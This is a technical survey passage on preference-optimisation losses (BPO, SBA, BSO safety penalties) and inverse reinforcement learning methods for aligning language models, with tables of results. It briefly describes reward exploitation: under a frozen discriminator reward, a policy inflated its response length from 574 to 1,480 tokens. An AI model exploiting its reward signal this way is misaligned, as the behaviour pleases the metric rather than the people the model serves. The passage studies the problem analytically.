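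Rearranging the identity shows that R_theta equals R_data exactly when pi_theta is pi*. Any Bregman divergence between the two ratios can therefore serve as a loss. With f again for the convex function, the divergence contains the unknown R_data in the term f'(R_theta) × R_data, averaged over labelled pairs. Multiplying by R_data turns an average over the original pairs into one over the reversed pairs, where R_theta becomes 1/R_theta. The loss per pair is then

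```
f'(R) × R - f(R) - f'(1/R)
```

where R is R_theta for the winner and loser, in that order. Everything in it comes from the same four log-probabilities that DPO uses.

The table lists the main instances, omitting constants. The last column is the derivative of the loss with respect to log R, which measures how strongly a pair pushes the policy towards its winner.

| Loss | Loss per pair | Push on log R |
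|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | log(1 + R) | R/(1 + R) |
| KLIEP | R + log R | 1 + R |
| LSIF | R² - 2/R | 2R² + 2/R |
| Basu's power (BA) | R^(lambda+1) - (1 + 1/lambda) × R^(-lambda) | (lambda + 1) × [R^(lambda+1) + R^(-lambda)] |
| Scaled Basu's power (SBA) | BA loss / [s × (lambda + 1)] | [R^(lambda+1) + R^(-lambda)] / s |

BA has the same gradient as KLIEP at lambda = 0 and as LSIF at lambda = 1. Its push at the start of training, where R = 1, is 2 × (lambda + 1), so changing lambda also changes the effective learning rate. Kim and colleagues introduced SBA to remove this side effect. With s = 4, SBA's push at R = 1 is 0.5 for any lambda, the same as DPO's.

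Other ways of rewriting the DPO loss can move its optimum. Kim and colleagues show this for the pairwise form of f-PO, an earlier generalisation, when it uses the Jeffrey divergence. If annotators prefer one response 75% of the time, the average loss is lowest when the model predicts a preference rate of about 65%.

### Easy pairs and wrong labels

The losses differ most on pairs the model is already confident about. The second column below gives the probability the model assigns to the observed label, 1/(1 + R), and the others give the push on log R. SBA uses s = 4 throughout.

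| R | Probability of the label | DPO | SBA, lambda = -0.5 | SBA, lambda = 0.5 | SBA, lambda = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99% | 0.01 | 0.05 | 2.50 | 62.8 |
| 0.1 | 91% | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 3.96 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 9% | 0.91 | 1.58 | 7.98 | 39.6 |

DPO's gradient on a pair is very small once the model orders the pair correctly with a wide margin. At lambda = 0.5, SBA's gradient is larger on such a pair than on one whose two responses the model scores about equally.

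DPO and SBA can still have the same optimum because the push from the opposite label grows in proportion. For every loss in the family, the push at 1/R is 1/R times the push at R. At R = 0.1, the opposite label's push is therefore 10 times as large, at 0.91 against 0.09 for DPO and 7.98 against 0.80 for SBA. If annotators choose the same winner in 10 of 11 comparisons, the pushes balance at R = 0.1 whichever loss is used.

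But most datasets contain each pair only once. Only what the model learns from other pairs then opposes the observed label, and R can keep falling. As it falls, DPO's push fades. For positive lambda, SBA's push increases and its loss has no lower limit, a weakness it shares with KLIEP and LSIF. Kim and colleagues saw large gradients when R became very small, and clipped R at 0.01 in their dialogue experiments. An ordinary clipping function gives a pair no gradient beyond the limit, so the push would grow until R fell to 0.01 and then stop.

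R is large when a careless annotator's wrong label contradicts what the model has learned from similar pairs. At R = 100, DPO's push is 0.99, but SBA's is 250 with lambda = 0.5. In a batch of 64 where the other 63 pairs have R near 1, that one label would have about eight times the influence of the rest combined. Positive values of lambda therefore appear to increase the damage from labels that strongly contradict what the model has learned, although *TokenRatio* recommends using lambda to handle noisy preference data.

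Negative values of lambda make the SBA loss behave more like DPO's. At lambda = -0.5 and s = 4, the SBA loss simplifies to the square root of R. It can't fall below zero, and its gradient shrinks on pairs that the model orders correctly.

### Measured gains over DPO

Kim and colleagues first tested BPO on dialogue. They fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on the preferred responses in Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset, then trained a separate copy with each loss for one pass over the pairs, using the same beta, batch size and learning rate. GPT-4 compared each model's answers with the dataset's preferred responses on 100 test prompts, judging every comparison twice with the order swapped. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its next-token probabilities, so higher entropy means more varied text.

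| Training | Win rate against preferred responses (%) | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 33.5 | 3.51 |
| DPO | 48.5 | 2.80 |
| KLIEP | 48.5 | 2.90 |
| LSIF | 50.5 | 2.91 |
| SBA | 57.0 | 3.01 |

SBA had both a higher win rate and higher entropy than DPO. The best versions of two competing generalisations of DPO, f-DPO and f-PO, also had higher win rates than DPO, at 53.5% and 54.5%, but lower entropy, at 2.37 and 2.53.

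The size of SBA's gain is uncertain. With 100 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of up to 5 points. The 57.0% win rate, at lambda = 1.2, is also the best from a sweep over lambda. SBA scored 48.0% at lambda = -0.5, 52.5% at 0.5 and 47.0% at 2.

In the same sweep, BA won 50.5% and SBA 56.5% at lambda = 1, although the two differ only by a constant factor at any given lambda. Kim and colleagues attribute such differences to gradient scale. But their optimiser, RMSprop, divides each update by a running average of recent gradient sizes, which should cancel most of a constant factor, so some of the 6-point gap may be noise.

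The gap between SBA and DPO was larger on summaries of Reddit posts. Summaries from a GPT-J model trained with SBA beat the preferred summaries 61.0% of the time, compared with 47.0% for DPO. The SBA run used lambda = -0.5, which gave no gain over DPO on dialogue.

The best-known result comes from training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a version of UltraFeedback. BPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 55.9% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 53.7% for SimPO and 48.2% for DPO. SimPO is the fair baseline because the BPO run was built on it. SimPO replaces the ratio to pi_ref with the policy's average log-probability per token and requires the preferred response to score higher than the rejected one by a fixed margin. Changing the loss therefore gained 2.2 points. The standard error on BPO's raw win rate was about 1.5 points, and the SimPO score came from an earlier paper.

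This run also falls outside the BPO theorem, because the derivation requires R to become 1/R when the winner and loser trade places. SimPO's margin keeps its sign after the swap, so its R doesn't meet this requirement unless the margin is zero. A Mistral-7B experiment with the ordinary DPO ratio is closer to the theory. In that experiment, BPO raised the length-controlled win rate from 15.1% to 19.1%.

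*TokenRatio* independently compares BPO, using the SBA loss, with DPO on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, measuring average accuracy on six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. BPO scored lower on both models, with 58.3 against 59.3 on Mistral and 65.7 against 66.2 on Llama. These benchmarks don't measure preference directly, and *TokenRatio* proposes a rival method, but the results show no sign of a general advantage for SBA.

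### What the optimality theorem assumes

If the theorem's conditions held exactly, every loss in the family would lead to the same policy as DPO, and there would be no reason to prefer one loss to another. Kim and colleagues justify their choice of loss on the grounds that, in practice, model capacity is limited and optimisation is imperfect.

The proof assumes that the model can match every ratio, that either response in any pair could win, and that pi_ref gives every response nonzero probability. A dataset of 60,000 pairs covers almost none of the possible comparisons, so the policy depends almost entirely on how the network generalises.

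The Bradley–Terry assumption is equally important. When preferences are circular, as described earlier, no policy can match every ratio, however flexible it is.

When no policy fits the preferences exactly, the fitted ratio depends on the loss. Suppose annotators prefer X to Y 90% of the time and Y to Z 90% of the time, but X to Z only 60%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first two rates imply that X beats Z nearly 99% of the time. With equal numbers of each pair and unlimited data, DPO predicts that X beats Y 68% of the time and Z 82% of the time. SBA with lambda = 0.5 predicts 64% and 76%. Both are compromises, and the theorem doesn't determine which is better.

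### Matching ratios token by token

DPO assigns one ratio to a whole response, though the model chooses one token at a time. *TokenRatio* defines a ratio at every position instead. Write w_t and l_t for the tokens at position t in the winner and the loser, and w_<t and l_<t for the text before them. The ratio is

```
R_t = { [pi_theta(l_t|x, l_<t) × pi_ref(w_t|x, w_<t)]
        / [pi_theta(w_t|x, w_<t) × pi_ref(l_t|x, l_<t)]  ×  v_t }^beta
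```

The derivation follows BPO, except that the value of a token replaces the reward of a response. This value is the total reward expected from choosing that token and sampling the rest from pi_ref. Each prefix (the prompt and the text so far) has its own partition function Z. When the winner's and loser's prefixes differ, their partition functions no longer cancel, which leaves the correction v_t = Z(x, l_<t)/Z(x, w_<t). If the winner's prefix is more promising, v_t is below 1, and the next token gets less credit for the preference.

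One version of the method trains a small extra network on the model's final layer to predict log Z. Another replaces the partition functions with KL divergences between pi_ref and the current policy at each prefix. The method then averages the SBA loss over positions up to the length of the shorter response, so anything after that point in the longer response gets no direct training signal.

The better version averaged 61.0 on the six benchmarks with Mistral 7B and 70.5 with Llama 3 8B. DPO averaged 59.3 and 66.2, and the best earlier token-level methods scored 59.7 and 67.9. The two versions scored within 0.3 points of each other on both models.

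The weakest assumption is that tokens from different texts can be compared. The method treats the 50th token of the winning response as preferred to the 50th token of the losing one, even if one continues a sentence about tax and the other closes a list. *TokenRatio* also defines the probability that one response beats another as the product of its token-level probabilities. Two 200-token responses that are equally good at every position would then each beat the other with probability 0.5^200, or about 6 × 10^-61, although the two probabilities should sum to one.

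Individual tokens also have no labels of their own, so on real data the loss fits R_t to the odds that the label of the whole pair is reversed, given both texts up to position t. Whether the method assigns credit to the right token depends on how well v_t accounts for everything that came earlier. The benchmark gains may be real, but they don't confirm the theoretical guarantee that the trained policy makes the best choice at each prefix.

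### Combining helpfulness and safety labels

A single preference label can't express that a response is helpful but dangerous. *BSO*, whose method is Bregman safety optimization, uses data in which annotators choose the more helpful response in each pair and separately mark each response as safe (s = 0) or unsafe (s = 1). It subtracts a fixed penalty K from the helpfulness reward of an unsafe response:

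```
r_safe(x, y) = r(x, y) - K × s(x, y)
```

Putting this reward into the formula for the optimal policy and dividing one response's probability by the other's gives three factors:

```
pi_safe(y_w|x) / pi_safe(y_l|x) = [pi_ref(y_w|x) / pi_ref(y_l|x)]
                                  × [odds that y_w is more helpful]^(1/beta)
                                  × exp(-K × (s_w - s_l) / beta)
```

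The data ratio is still the odds that the helpfulness label is reversed. The safety labels enter the model ratio, which is DPO's R multiplied by exp(-K × (s_w - s_l)). Swapping the responses also inverts this factor, so the BPO loss applies unchanged. With the logistic loss, the result matches SafeDPO, an earlier method that added a safety margin to DPO without deriving the margin from a reward.

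Suppose response C in the running example is unsafe. At beta = 1, a penalty of 2 changes the optimal policy from (0.30, 0.35, 0.35) to (0.43, 0.50, 0.07). A and B keep their relative probabilities because both are safe. C's helpfulness reward is 1.07 higher than A's, so any penalty above 1.07 makes A better than C overall.

The labels combine as follows at the start of training, with K = 2 and the logistic loss.

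| More helpful response | Less helpful response | Starting R | Push towards the more helpful response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 1 | 0.50 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 7.39 | 0.88 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 1 | 0.50 |

The penalty changes the size of a pair's update but never its direction, so a pair with an unsafe winner still makes the unsafe response more likely. With many comparisons of C and A, the net update correctly favours A, because the 26% of comparisons that A wins have a larger total effect than the 74% that C wins. If the dataset compares them only once and C won, the only update from that comparison favours C, the unsafe response.

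*BSO* therefore edits the data before training. It swaps the winner and loser when only the winner is unsafe, and drops the pair when both are unsafe. The paper's stated reason is that a penalty large enough to enforce safety makes exp(K) numerically unmanageable, but the swap also makes training favor the safe response.

The swap also changes the target. In the edited data, the safe response wins every comparison with an unsafe one, so the data ratio is zero. The best policy then gives unsafe responses zero probability for any value of K, which in the example means (0.46, 0.54, 0). An infinite penalty would produce the same policy, which may be what developers want. But the main theorem applies only to a finite penalty and unedited labels, so it doesn't cover the loss that *BSO* trains with.

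Dropping pairs also has a drawback. If both responses to a dangerous prompt are unsafe, the ideal update would make both less likely, but a loss based on comparisons can't do that because it depends only on the difference between the two. The prompts that most often draw unsafe answers may therefore contribute least to training.

The experiments used PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, which has about 27,000 training pairs and 3,000 test pairs, and two small models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-3B. The baselines included SafeDPO and Safe RLHF, which trains separate reward and cost models before reinforcement learning. A reward model scored helpfulness, and a cost model classified each answer as harmless or harmful. *BSO* reports that its method had the best combination of helpfulness and harmlessness on both models, with a smaller lead on Llama. The method also ranked first on both measures in a second evaluation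 of the Llama models, with DeepSeek-V4 as the judge.

The results depended on tuning. On Qwen, the best penalty among eight values from 5 to 50 was 30, and at that value the method was only slightly more harmless than SafeDPO. The best lambda was 0.2, and both scores collapsed at 0.6 and above. Because the same reward and cost models scored these sweeps and the main comparison, the comparison favours the method with more settings to tune.

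A penalty of 30 is also hard to reconcile with the printed loss. For a pair with a safe winner and an unsafe loser, R starts at exp(30). With lambda = 0.2 and s = 4, the push from that pair is about 10^15, compared with 0.5 from a pair with matching safety labels. The logistic loss would give the first pair a push of 1. The listed settings cap the size of each batch's gradient at 10, but the cap shrinks every pair's contribution by the same factor. Unless the code also limits R, the model would learn almost nothing about helpfulness among safe answers from any batch containing one such pair. The collapse at higher lambda fits this explanation, since the push grows as exp(30 × (1 + lambda)).

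The method's reward also gives every unsafe response the same penalty, whether it is a mildly rude answer or instructions for a weapon. *BSO* acknowledges that its conclusions may not extend to graded or context-dependent judgements of harm.

### Ranked lists

Annotators provide more information by ranking five responses than by choosing between two. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* converts such rankings into two distributions over single responses, so its ratio is between response densities, while the ratio in BPO is the odds of a label.

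For a list of k responses, the method picks a rank i to count as preferred, with probability proportional to k - i. It then picks a lower rank j to count as non-preferred, with probability proportional to j - i. With five responses, the weights are:

| Rank | Weight as preferred | Weight as non-preferred | Quotient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0 | infinite |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 1.5 |
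| 4 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.54 | 0 |

The density ratio of a response averages over the ranks it tends to occupy in different lists. The ratio follows the true ranking if the quotient never increases down the list. These weights meet that condition, but other reasonable-looking schemes don't. For example, if developers split lists of four into two pairs, first against second and third against fourth, the quotients would be infinite, 0, infinite and 0. A response that usually came third could then get a higher ratio than one that usually came second.

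Training fits the implicit reward to an increasing function of the density ratio. The loss comes from a standard formula that expresses a divergence between two distributions as the best score any function can reach at separating their samples. With the reverse KL divergence, the ideal reward is the logarithm of the ratio. With total variation, another divergence, the ideal reward only separates ratios above 1 from those below 1. The theorem on ranking still holds because it allows ties. The policy may be unable to match the ideal rewards because its probabilities have to sum to one, as with other losses that score responses one at a time.

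GPT-4.1-mini compared each trained model's answers with those of its base model on 805 AlpacaEval prompts. PL-DPO, which extends DPO to rankings, served as a baseline.

| Win rate against the base model (%) | Qwen 1.5B | Gemma 2B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 81.2 | 65.8 | 94.8 | 55.3 |
| Reverse KL | 70.1 | 69.1 | 88.3 | 51.2 |
| PL-DPO | 56.5 | 51.3 | 68.9 | 48.6 |

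The total variation loss did best on three of the four models, even though its ideal reward carries the least information about order, so preserving the full ranking probably doesn't explain its success.

The models also recovered the rankings only weakly. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, the correlation between the model's ordering of held-out responses and the target ordering rose from 0.03 to 0.16 with reverse KL, versus 0.10 for DPO on pairs. The trained model picked the top response out of five 29% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. These tests ordered responses by average log-probability per token, but the theorem's main guarantee applies to the log-ratio to the reference.

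The theory's weakest assumption is that all responses in a list are independent samples from one distribution. The experiments violated this assumption by design, because five models of different ability wrote the candidates. As a result, the ratio partly measures which model probably wrote a response.

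## Learning a reward from demonstrations by inverse reinforcement learning

Demonstrations contain no comparisons or rejected answers, so inverse reinforcement learning has to infer the reward from good examples alone. The main choice is whether to use a fixed model or the model being trained in the denominator of the ratio, because this determines whether a usable reward is left when training ends.

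### Many rewards explain the same behaviour

A reward of zero for every response makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with anything the experts do. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning removes most of this ambiguity by choosing, among all policies that match the experts' average features, the one with the highest entropy. That policy spreads its probability as evenly as the averages allow.

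In the running example, suppose the experts give responses A, B and C with the same probabilities as p+, (0.30, 0.35, 0.35). Suppose also that the responses are 10, 20 and 30 words long and that length is the only feature. The experts' responses average 20.5 words. The most even distribution with that average is (0.31, 0.33, 0.36). Its probabilities are proportional to exp(0.0075 × length), so the inferred reward is 0.0075 per word.

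Zeng and colleagues note that maximising entropy under such constraints is the dual (an equivalent formulation) of fitting a linear reward by maximum likelihood, under the assumption that experts choose each response with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward.

If the reward can take any value for each response, and a KL penalty towards pi_ref replaces the entropy, the most likely reward is again beta × log(p_E/pi_ref) plus a constant for each prompt. Here p_E is the experts' distribution. This reward depends on the reference. With beta = 1 and pi_ref in the denominator, C has a reward of 0.56 and B has 0.15. With a uniform reference, their rewards are equal because the experts use them equally often. The reward therefore measures how the experts differ from a chosen model, which may not be what they value.

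### The reward that comes from matching experts

Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations minimises the forward KL divergence, KL(p_E || pi_theta). In *Inverse-RLignment*, Sun and van der Schaar (2024) also consider the reverse KL divergence, KL(pi_theta || p_E), which is averaged over the model's own responses.

The direction of the KL divergence affects which mistakes it penalises most. Suppose experts answer A half the time and B half the time, and never answer C. A policy that always answers A has an infinite forward KL, because it never produces B, but a reverse KL of 0.69. A policy that answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 has a forward KL of 0.22 but an infinite reverse KL, because it sometimes produces C. Forward KL therefore favours policies that cover everything experts do, while reverse KL favours policies that avoid what experts don't do. Xiao, Li and colleagues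 point out that both have the same optimum given full data coverage and an unlimited model, so the choice matters only when coverage is incomplete or the model is limited.

Minimising the reverse KL means using log(p_E/pi_theta) as the reward, as described earlier. The log-odds of a discriminator D, log D - log(1 - D), estimate this reward. Training alternates between updating the discriminator and the policy.

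### GAIL and AIRL

This alternating scheme comes from research on robots and simulated control. Ho and Ermon's *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (GAIL, 2016) matches the learner's occupancy measure to the experts', where an occupancy measure records how often a policy reaches each state and takes each action there. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) describes the underlying inverse problem as finding a cost that is low for the experts and high for even the best competing policy, subject to a penalty on the cost function. With GAIL's penalty, this reduces to minimising the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of the KL divergence, between the two occupancy measures, with an entropy bonus.

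GAIL outputs a policy and doesn't recover the reward function, so *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) doesn't classify it fully as inverse reinforcement learning.

*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) introduced AIRL, which changes the form of the discriminator so that a reward can be recovered. Written for whole responses, it is

```
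D(x, y) = exp f(x, y) / [exp f(x, y) + pi_theta(y|x)]

log D - log(1 - D) = f(x, y) - log pi_theta(y|x)
```

The policy's probability is known, so the network only has to learn f. *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows that using these log-odds as the reward minimises the reverse KL to the experts. *Demonstration-efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (2020) adds that, at the optimum, f is the log-probability of the optimal policy, which here is log p_E.

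The two methods also differ in how they turn the discriminator's output into a reward. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, use yet another form, log D, in their language-model method PARED. If D is the probability that a response came from an expert, the rewards at different values of p_E/pi_theta are:

| Method | Reward | Ratio 0.1 | Ratio 1 | Ratio 10 |
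|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | -log(1 - D) | 0.10 | 0.69 | 2.40 |
| AIRL | log D - log(1 - D) | -2.30 | 0 | 2.30 |
| PARED | log D | -2.40 | -0.69 | -0.10 |

GAIL's reward varies most among responses that look like an expert's, while log D varies most among those that don't. If a method gave either reward to every token, the reward's sign would also matter. GAIL's reward is always positive, so longer responses would get more total reward even if every token were indistinguishable from an expert's. Because log D is negative, it would favor shorter responses. This problem doesn't arise when the whole response gets one reward.

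AIRL also splits f into a reward and a shaping term, gamma × h(next state) - h(current state), where gamma discounts later rewards. The split is meant to produce a reward that still works when the environment changes. According to *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), if the true reward depends only on the state, AIRL with a state-only reward identifies it up to a constant. This restriction rules out very little for text, because the state after each step contains every token so far, including the last action. With gamma = 1 and h set to zero at the end, the shaping terms over a response add up to -h(prompt), so they can move credit between tokens but change the response's total only by a constant for each prompt.

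### Why the adversarial reward vanishes

As the policy approaches the experts, p_E/pi_theta tends to 1 for every response, so the log-ratio tends to zero. GAIL's reward tends to 0.69 and log D to -0.69, but a reward that is the same for every response gives the policy no more guidance than a reward of zero.

The next table follows the running example from pi_ref to the experts' distribution, with an intermediate policy on the way.

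| Policy (A, B, C) | log(p_E/pi_theta) for A, B, C | log(p_E/pi_ref) for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | -0.51, 0.15, 0.56 | -0.51, 0.15, 0.56 |
| 0.40, 0.33, 0.27 | -0.28, 0.05, 0.26 | -0.51, 0.15, 0.56 |
| 0.30, 0.35, 0.35 | 0, 0, 0 | -0.51, 0.15, 0.56 |

After successful training, the reward with pi_theta in the denominator can't rank answers. Developers who used it to train a new copy of pi_ref with a KL penalty would get pi_ref back. The reward with pi_ref in the denominator still ranks C above B above A, so developers can use it to train a new copy or choose among candidate answers. Training needs the right KL penalty, because without one the best policy always answers C, although experts do so only 35% of the time.

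The two rewards lead to the same optimum if beta = 1, because

```
log(p_E/pi_theta) = log(p_E/pi_ref) - log(pi_theta/pi_ref)
```

The average of the last term is KL(pi_theta || pi_ref), so the moving reward is the fixed reward with the KL penalty built in. AIRL separates the fixed reward from the penalty. Subtracting log pi_ref from f gives log(p_E/pi_ref), which remains useful after the discriminator can no longer distinguish the policy from the experts.

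Refitting the reward while also penalising distance from pi_ref counts the penalty twice. At beta = 1, the best compromise is the middle row of the table, partway between pi_ref and the expert distribution p_E. Fully optimising the policy between refits wouldn't settle there, because the first round would reach p_E, the refitted reward would be zero, and the penalty would then move the policy back to pi_ref. Practical methods avoid this cycle by taking small policy steps and refitting often.

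*Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) explains why AIRL is less exposed to the problem. AIRL's policy update holds only f fixed and recalculates the discriminator's -log pi_theta term as the policy changes, which makes the update an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with an entropy bonus. The paper shows that AIRL is a special case of a non-adversarial method.

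### Inverse-RLignment, SPIN and GSIL

The early language-model methods mostly avoided alternating updates, which had a reputation for instability and high cost. Sun and van der Schaar's derivation leads to an adversarial method, but Wiliński and colleagues explain that the experiments in *Inverse-RLignment* used a simpler recipe:

1. Fine-tune the initial model on the demonstrations.
2. Train a discriminator to separate the fine-tuned model's responses from the initial model's.
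3. Freeze the discriminator, sample several responses from the fine-tuned model, and keep the one with the highest score.

The discriminator estimates the ratio of the fine-tuned model to the initial one, so its reward doesn't vanish. Selecting by this reward can also improve on imitation. If the fine-tuned model matches p+ exactly in the example, choosing the higher-reward sample of two raises the share of Cs from 35% to 58% and average approval from 0.60 to 0.73. This gain depends on the experts differing from the initial model in ways that annotators like. With the experts described earlier, who answer A 60% of the time, the same selection would make A even more common.

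Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) needs no separate discriminator. As Zeng and colleagues describe it, each round starts with the current policy, pi_t, writing a response to every prompt in the demonstration set. Training then minimises a DPO-like loss with the demonstration as winner, the model's own response as loser and pi_t as the reference:

```
-log sigma( beta × log[pi_theta(y_demo|x) / pi_t(y_demo|x)]
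          - beta × log[pi_theta(y_own|x) / pi_t(y_own|x)] )
```

The resulting policy becomes pi_t for the next round. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the best policy in each round is proportional to pi_t × (p_E/pi_t)^(1/beta). At beta = 1, the policy matches the expert distribution p_E after a single round. At beta = 0.5, the example's first round overshoots to (0.15, 0.34, 0.51) and the second returns to pi_ref. With smaller values of beta, the swings would grow if each round ran to its optimum. Limiting the number of training steps prevents this, but the policy then depends as much on when training stops as on the loss.

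Generalised self-imitation learning (GSIL), from Xiao, Li and colleagues, replaces SPIN's pairs with separate classification terms for demonstrations and self-generated responses. This works because pi_t × p_E/pi_t already sums to one, so there is no unknown partition function to cancel within a pair. GSIL produced the gains over supervised fine-tuning on GSM8K and HumanEval reported earlier. Xiao, Li and colleagues also report that it beat SPIN, and that it beat DPO on some mathematics, reasoning and coding benchmarks. These results are from 2024 and used a 7-billion-parameter model, so they are weak evidence about current systems.

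### PARED and its eight features

PARED returns to alternating updates but severely limits what the discriminator can see. Wiliński and colleagues tested it mainly on contextual alignment, where the same prompt needs different answers for adults and children. The procedure for the main experiment was:

1. GPT-5.1 wrote 4,000 demonstrations for prompts from Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset, half for each audience.
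2. A fixed procedure reduced every response to eight numbers. These were helpfulness and harmlessness scores from Gemma 3 27B, the proportions of five automatically extracted topics, and length.
3. For each audience, a logistic regression on the eight numbers, their squares and their pairwise products learned to separate demonstrations from the policy's responses.
4. The policy, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, trained for 1,250 steps with log D as its reward and a KL weight of 0.01. It used GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each response against others to the same prompt.
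5. After a short warm-up, the discriminator refitted before scoring each new batch. Half the weight went to the initial data and half to responses from the last 30 steps with their matching demonstrations.

The discriminator has only 44 coefficients and an intercept, so developers can read off which features raise the reward.

Gemini 2.5 Flash compared each trained model with the original instruction-tuned model in both presentation orders. The win rates below exclude ties, defined as cases where the verdict changed with the order. "Direct reward" is reinforcement learning on the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores, with no discriminator. The DPO runs used demonstrations as winners and saved Qwen responses as losers.

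| Win rate against the original model (%) | Qwen, adult/child prompts | Gemma 3 4B, adult/child prompts | Qwen, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 79.0 | 50.1 | 56.1 |
| DPO | 46.9 | 47.1 | – |
| Direct reward | 72.4 | 68.4 | – |
| PARED | 72.1 | 51.7 | 71.7 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 82.0 | 54.2 | – |
| Fine-tuning, then direct reward | 73.8 | 75.9 | – |
| Fine-tuning, then PARED | 85.8 | 61.8 | 66.6 |

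The highest win rate is 85.8%, for Qwen, with a 95% interval of 83.0 to 88.2. The rate was 80.1% for adults and 91.5% for children. With only 500 demonstrations, fine-tuning alone won 57.9%, PARED alone won 64.6%, and the two together won 65.5%. The intervals account for the choice of prompts but not for variation between training runs.

The direct-reward runs are the most informative control. They used the same scores from the 27-billion-parameter evaluator but did not learn from demonstrations during reinforcement learning. They beat PARED by 14 to 17 points on Gemma and tied with it on Qwen without prior fine-tuning. PARED was clearly better only on the fine-tuned Qwen model. Much of PARED's benefit may therefore come from the larger evaluator's helpfulness and safety scores, which PARED uses as features, rather than from the demonstrations. The DPO comparison is less informative because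 DPO trained for only 250 steps and because the losing responses in Gemma's data came from Qwen.

Wiliński and colleagues also compared frozen and refitted rewards in PARED. When they froze the discriminator after its initial fit and started from the fine-tuned Qwen model, average response length grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens. The discriminator's coefficients explain this growth, since length raised the estimated probability that an expert had written the response. By the end, the discriminator almost always scored the policy's responses above the experts'. When they refitted the discriminator instead, the final average length was 648 tokens.

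| Win rate against the original model (%) | Frozen | Refitted |
|---|---|---|
| Eight features, no prior fine-tuning | 67.0 | 72.1 |
| Eight features, after fine-tuning | 58.1 | 85.8 |
| Without length, no prior fine-tuning | 83.2 | 84.6 |
| Without length, after fine-tuning | 83.7 | 84.6 |

A fixed reward may still be reusable despite this failure. With log D frozen and beta = 0.01, the optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by D^100, up to normalization. Raising D from 0.5 to 0.6 then makes a response about 80 million times as likely relative to the rest. Training stops long before the policy reaches this optimum, but such a weak penalty still lets it exploit any error in the frozen reward. A fairer test would tune beta separately for the frozen runs.

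The scores without length come from a separate evaluation batch, so small differences between the upper and lower halves of the table mean little. Even so, removing length made a frozen reward nearly as good as PARED's best configuration, so choosing the features well may matter more than refitting the reward.

It is also unclear what PARED was optimising in the fine-tuned runs, because closer imitation of the eight features can't explain the improvement in win rate. After fine-tuning, Qwen's responses were already so close to the demonstrations that the discriminator had an AUC of only 0.52. (AUC is the probability that it scores a random demonstration above a random policy response, so guessing would give 0.5.) By the last measurement, the win rate had risen from 79.0% to 85.8%, but the distance between the responses' feature vectors and the demonstrations' had roughly tripled, from 0.0075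 to 0.0236.

GRPO may be part of the explanation. In the standard version that Zeng and colleagues describe, the update divides each reward's difference from the group average by the group's standard deviation, so shrinking all the rewards by a factor of 100 doesn't change the size of the updates. If PARED used this version, the policy kept receiving updates of the same size even when the reward signal had almost vanished.

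### RARO and its paired critic

Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, applied the same idea to models that reason before answering. For such models, the probability of an expert's answer is a sum over every chain of reasoning that could lead to it. Nobody can compute that sum, so we can't use maximum-likelihood training on answers alone. The gradient for a reward function is simpler, because it raises the reward of expert answers and lowers the reward of the policy's own answers. The policy is then trained on this reward by reinforcement learning.

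In the first version of the method, a critic classified each answer on its own as coming from an expert or the policy. This became unstable as the policy improved. Once the policy's answers are indistinguishable from the expert's, the critic is no more accurate than chance, and the policy gets a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability. The average reward is then the same for every answer, so differences in reward are only noise.

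Relativistic adversarial reasoning optimisation (RARO) shows the critic both answers to a question and lets it choose one or declare a tie. The rewards are:

| Critic's verdict | Critic's reward | Policy's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the expert's answer | 1 | 0 |
| Picks the policy's answer | 0 | 1 |
| Tie | tau_crit | tau_pol |

Both tie rewards lie between 0 and 1. A critic that maximises its expected reward declares a tie when its confidence in the better guess is below tau_crit, so ties are useful only if tau_crit is above 0.5. When every verdict is a tie, the policy's reward is constant, so the noise disappears.

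The critic's task is again to estimate a ratio. If one answer of a pair comes from p_E and the other from pi_theta, the odds that y_1 is the expert's are

```
[p_E(y_1|x) / pi_theta(y_1|x)] / [p_E(y_2|x) / pi_theta(y_2|x)]
```

In the running example, a critic comparing C and A at the start of training should assign a 74% probability to C being the expert's. This falls to 63% at the intermediate policy and 50% at the end. With tau_crit at 0.65, the critic would start labeling this pair a tie before the policy had finished learning. So although ties make the end of training more stable, they can also stop training early.

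In RARO, the policy and critic share the weights of one language model. Each training batch mixes policy and critic tasks, and a buffer of earlier answers stops the critic from forgetting mistakes that the policy no longer makes. Unlike standard GRPO, RARO doesn't divide rewards by their standard deviation, so small differences in reward produce small updates.

Cai and colleagues tested RARO on three tasks with Qwen2.5 models. They report these gains over the best baseline that used no verifier (a program that checks answers):

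| Task | Model size | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Countdown: combine four integers to make 24 | 1.5 billion | 13.7 points of accuracy |
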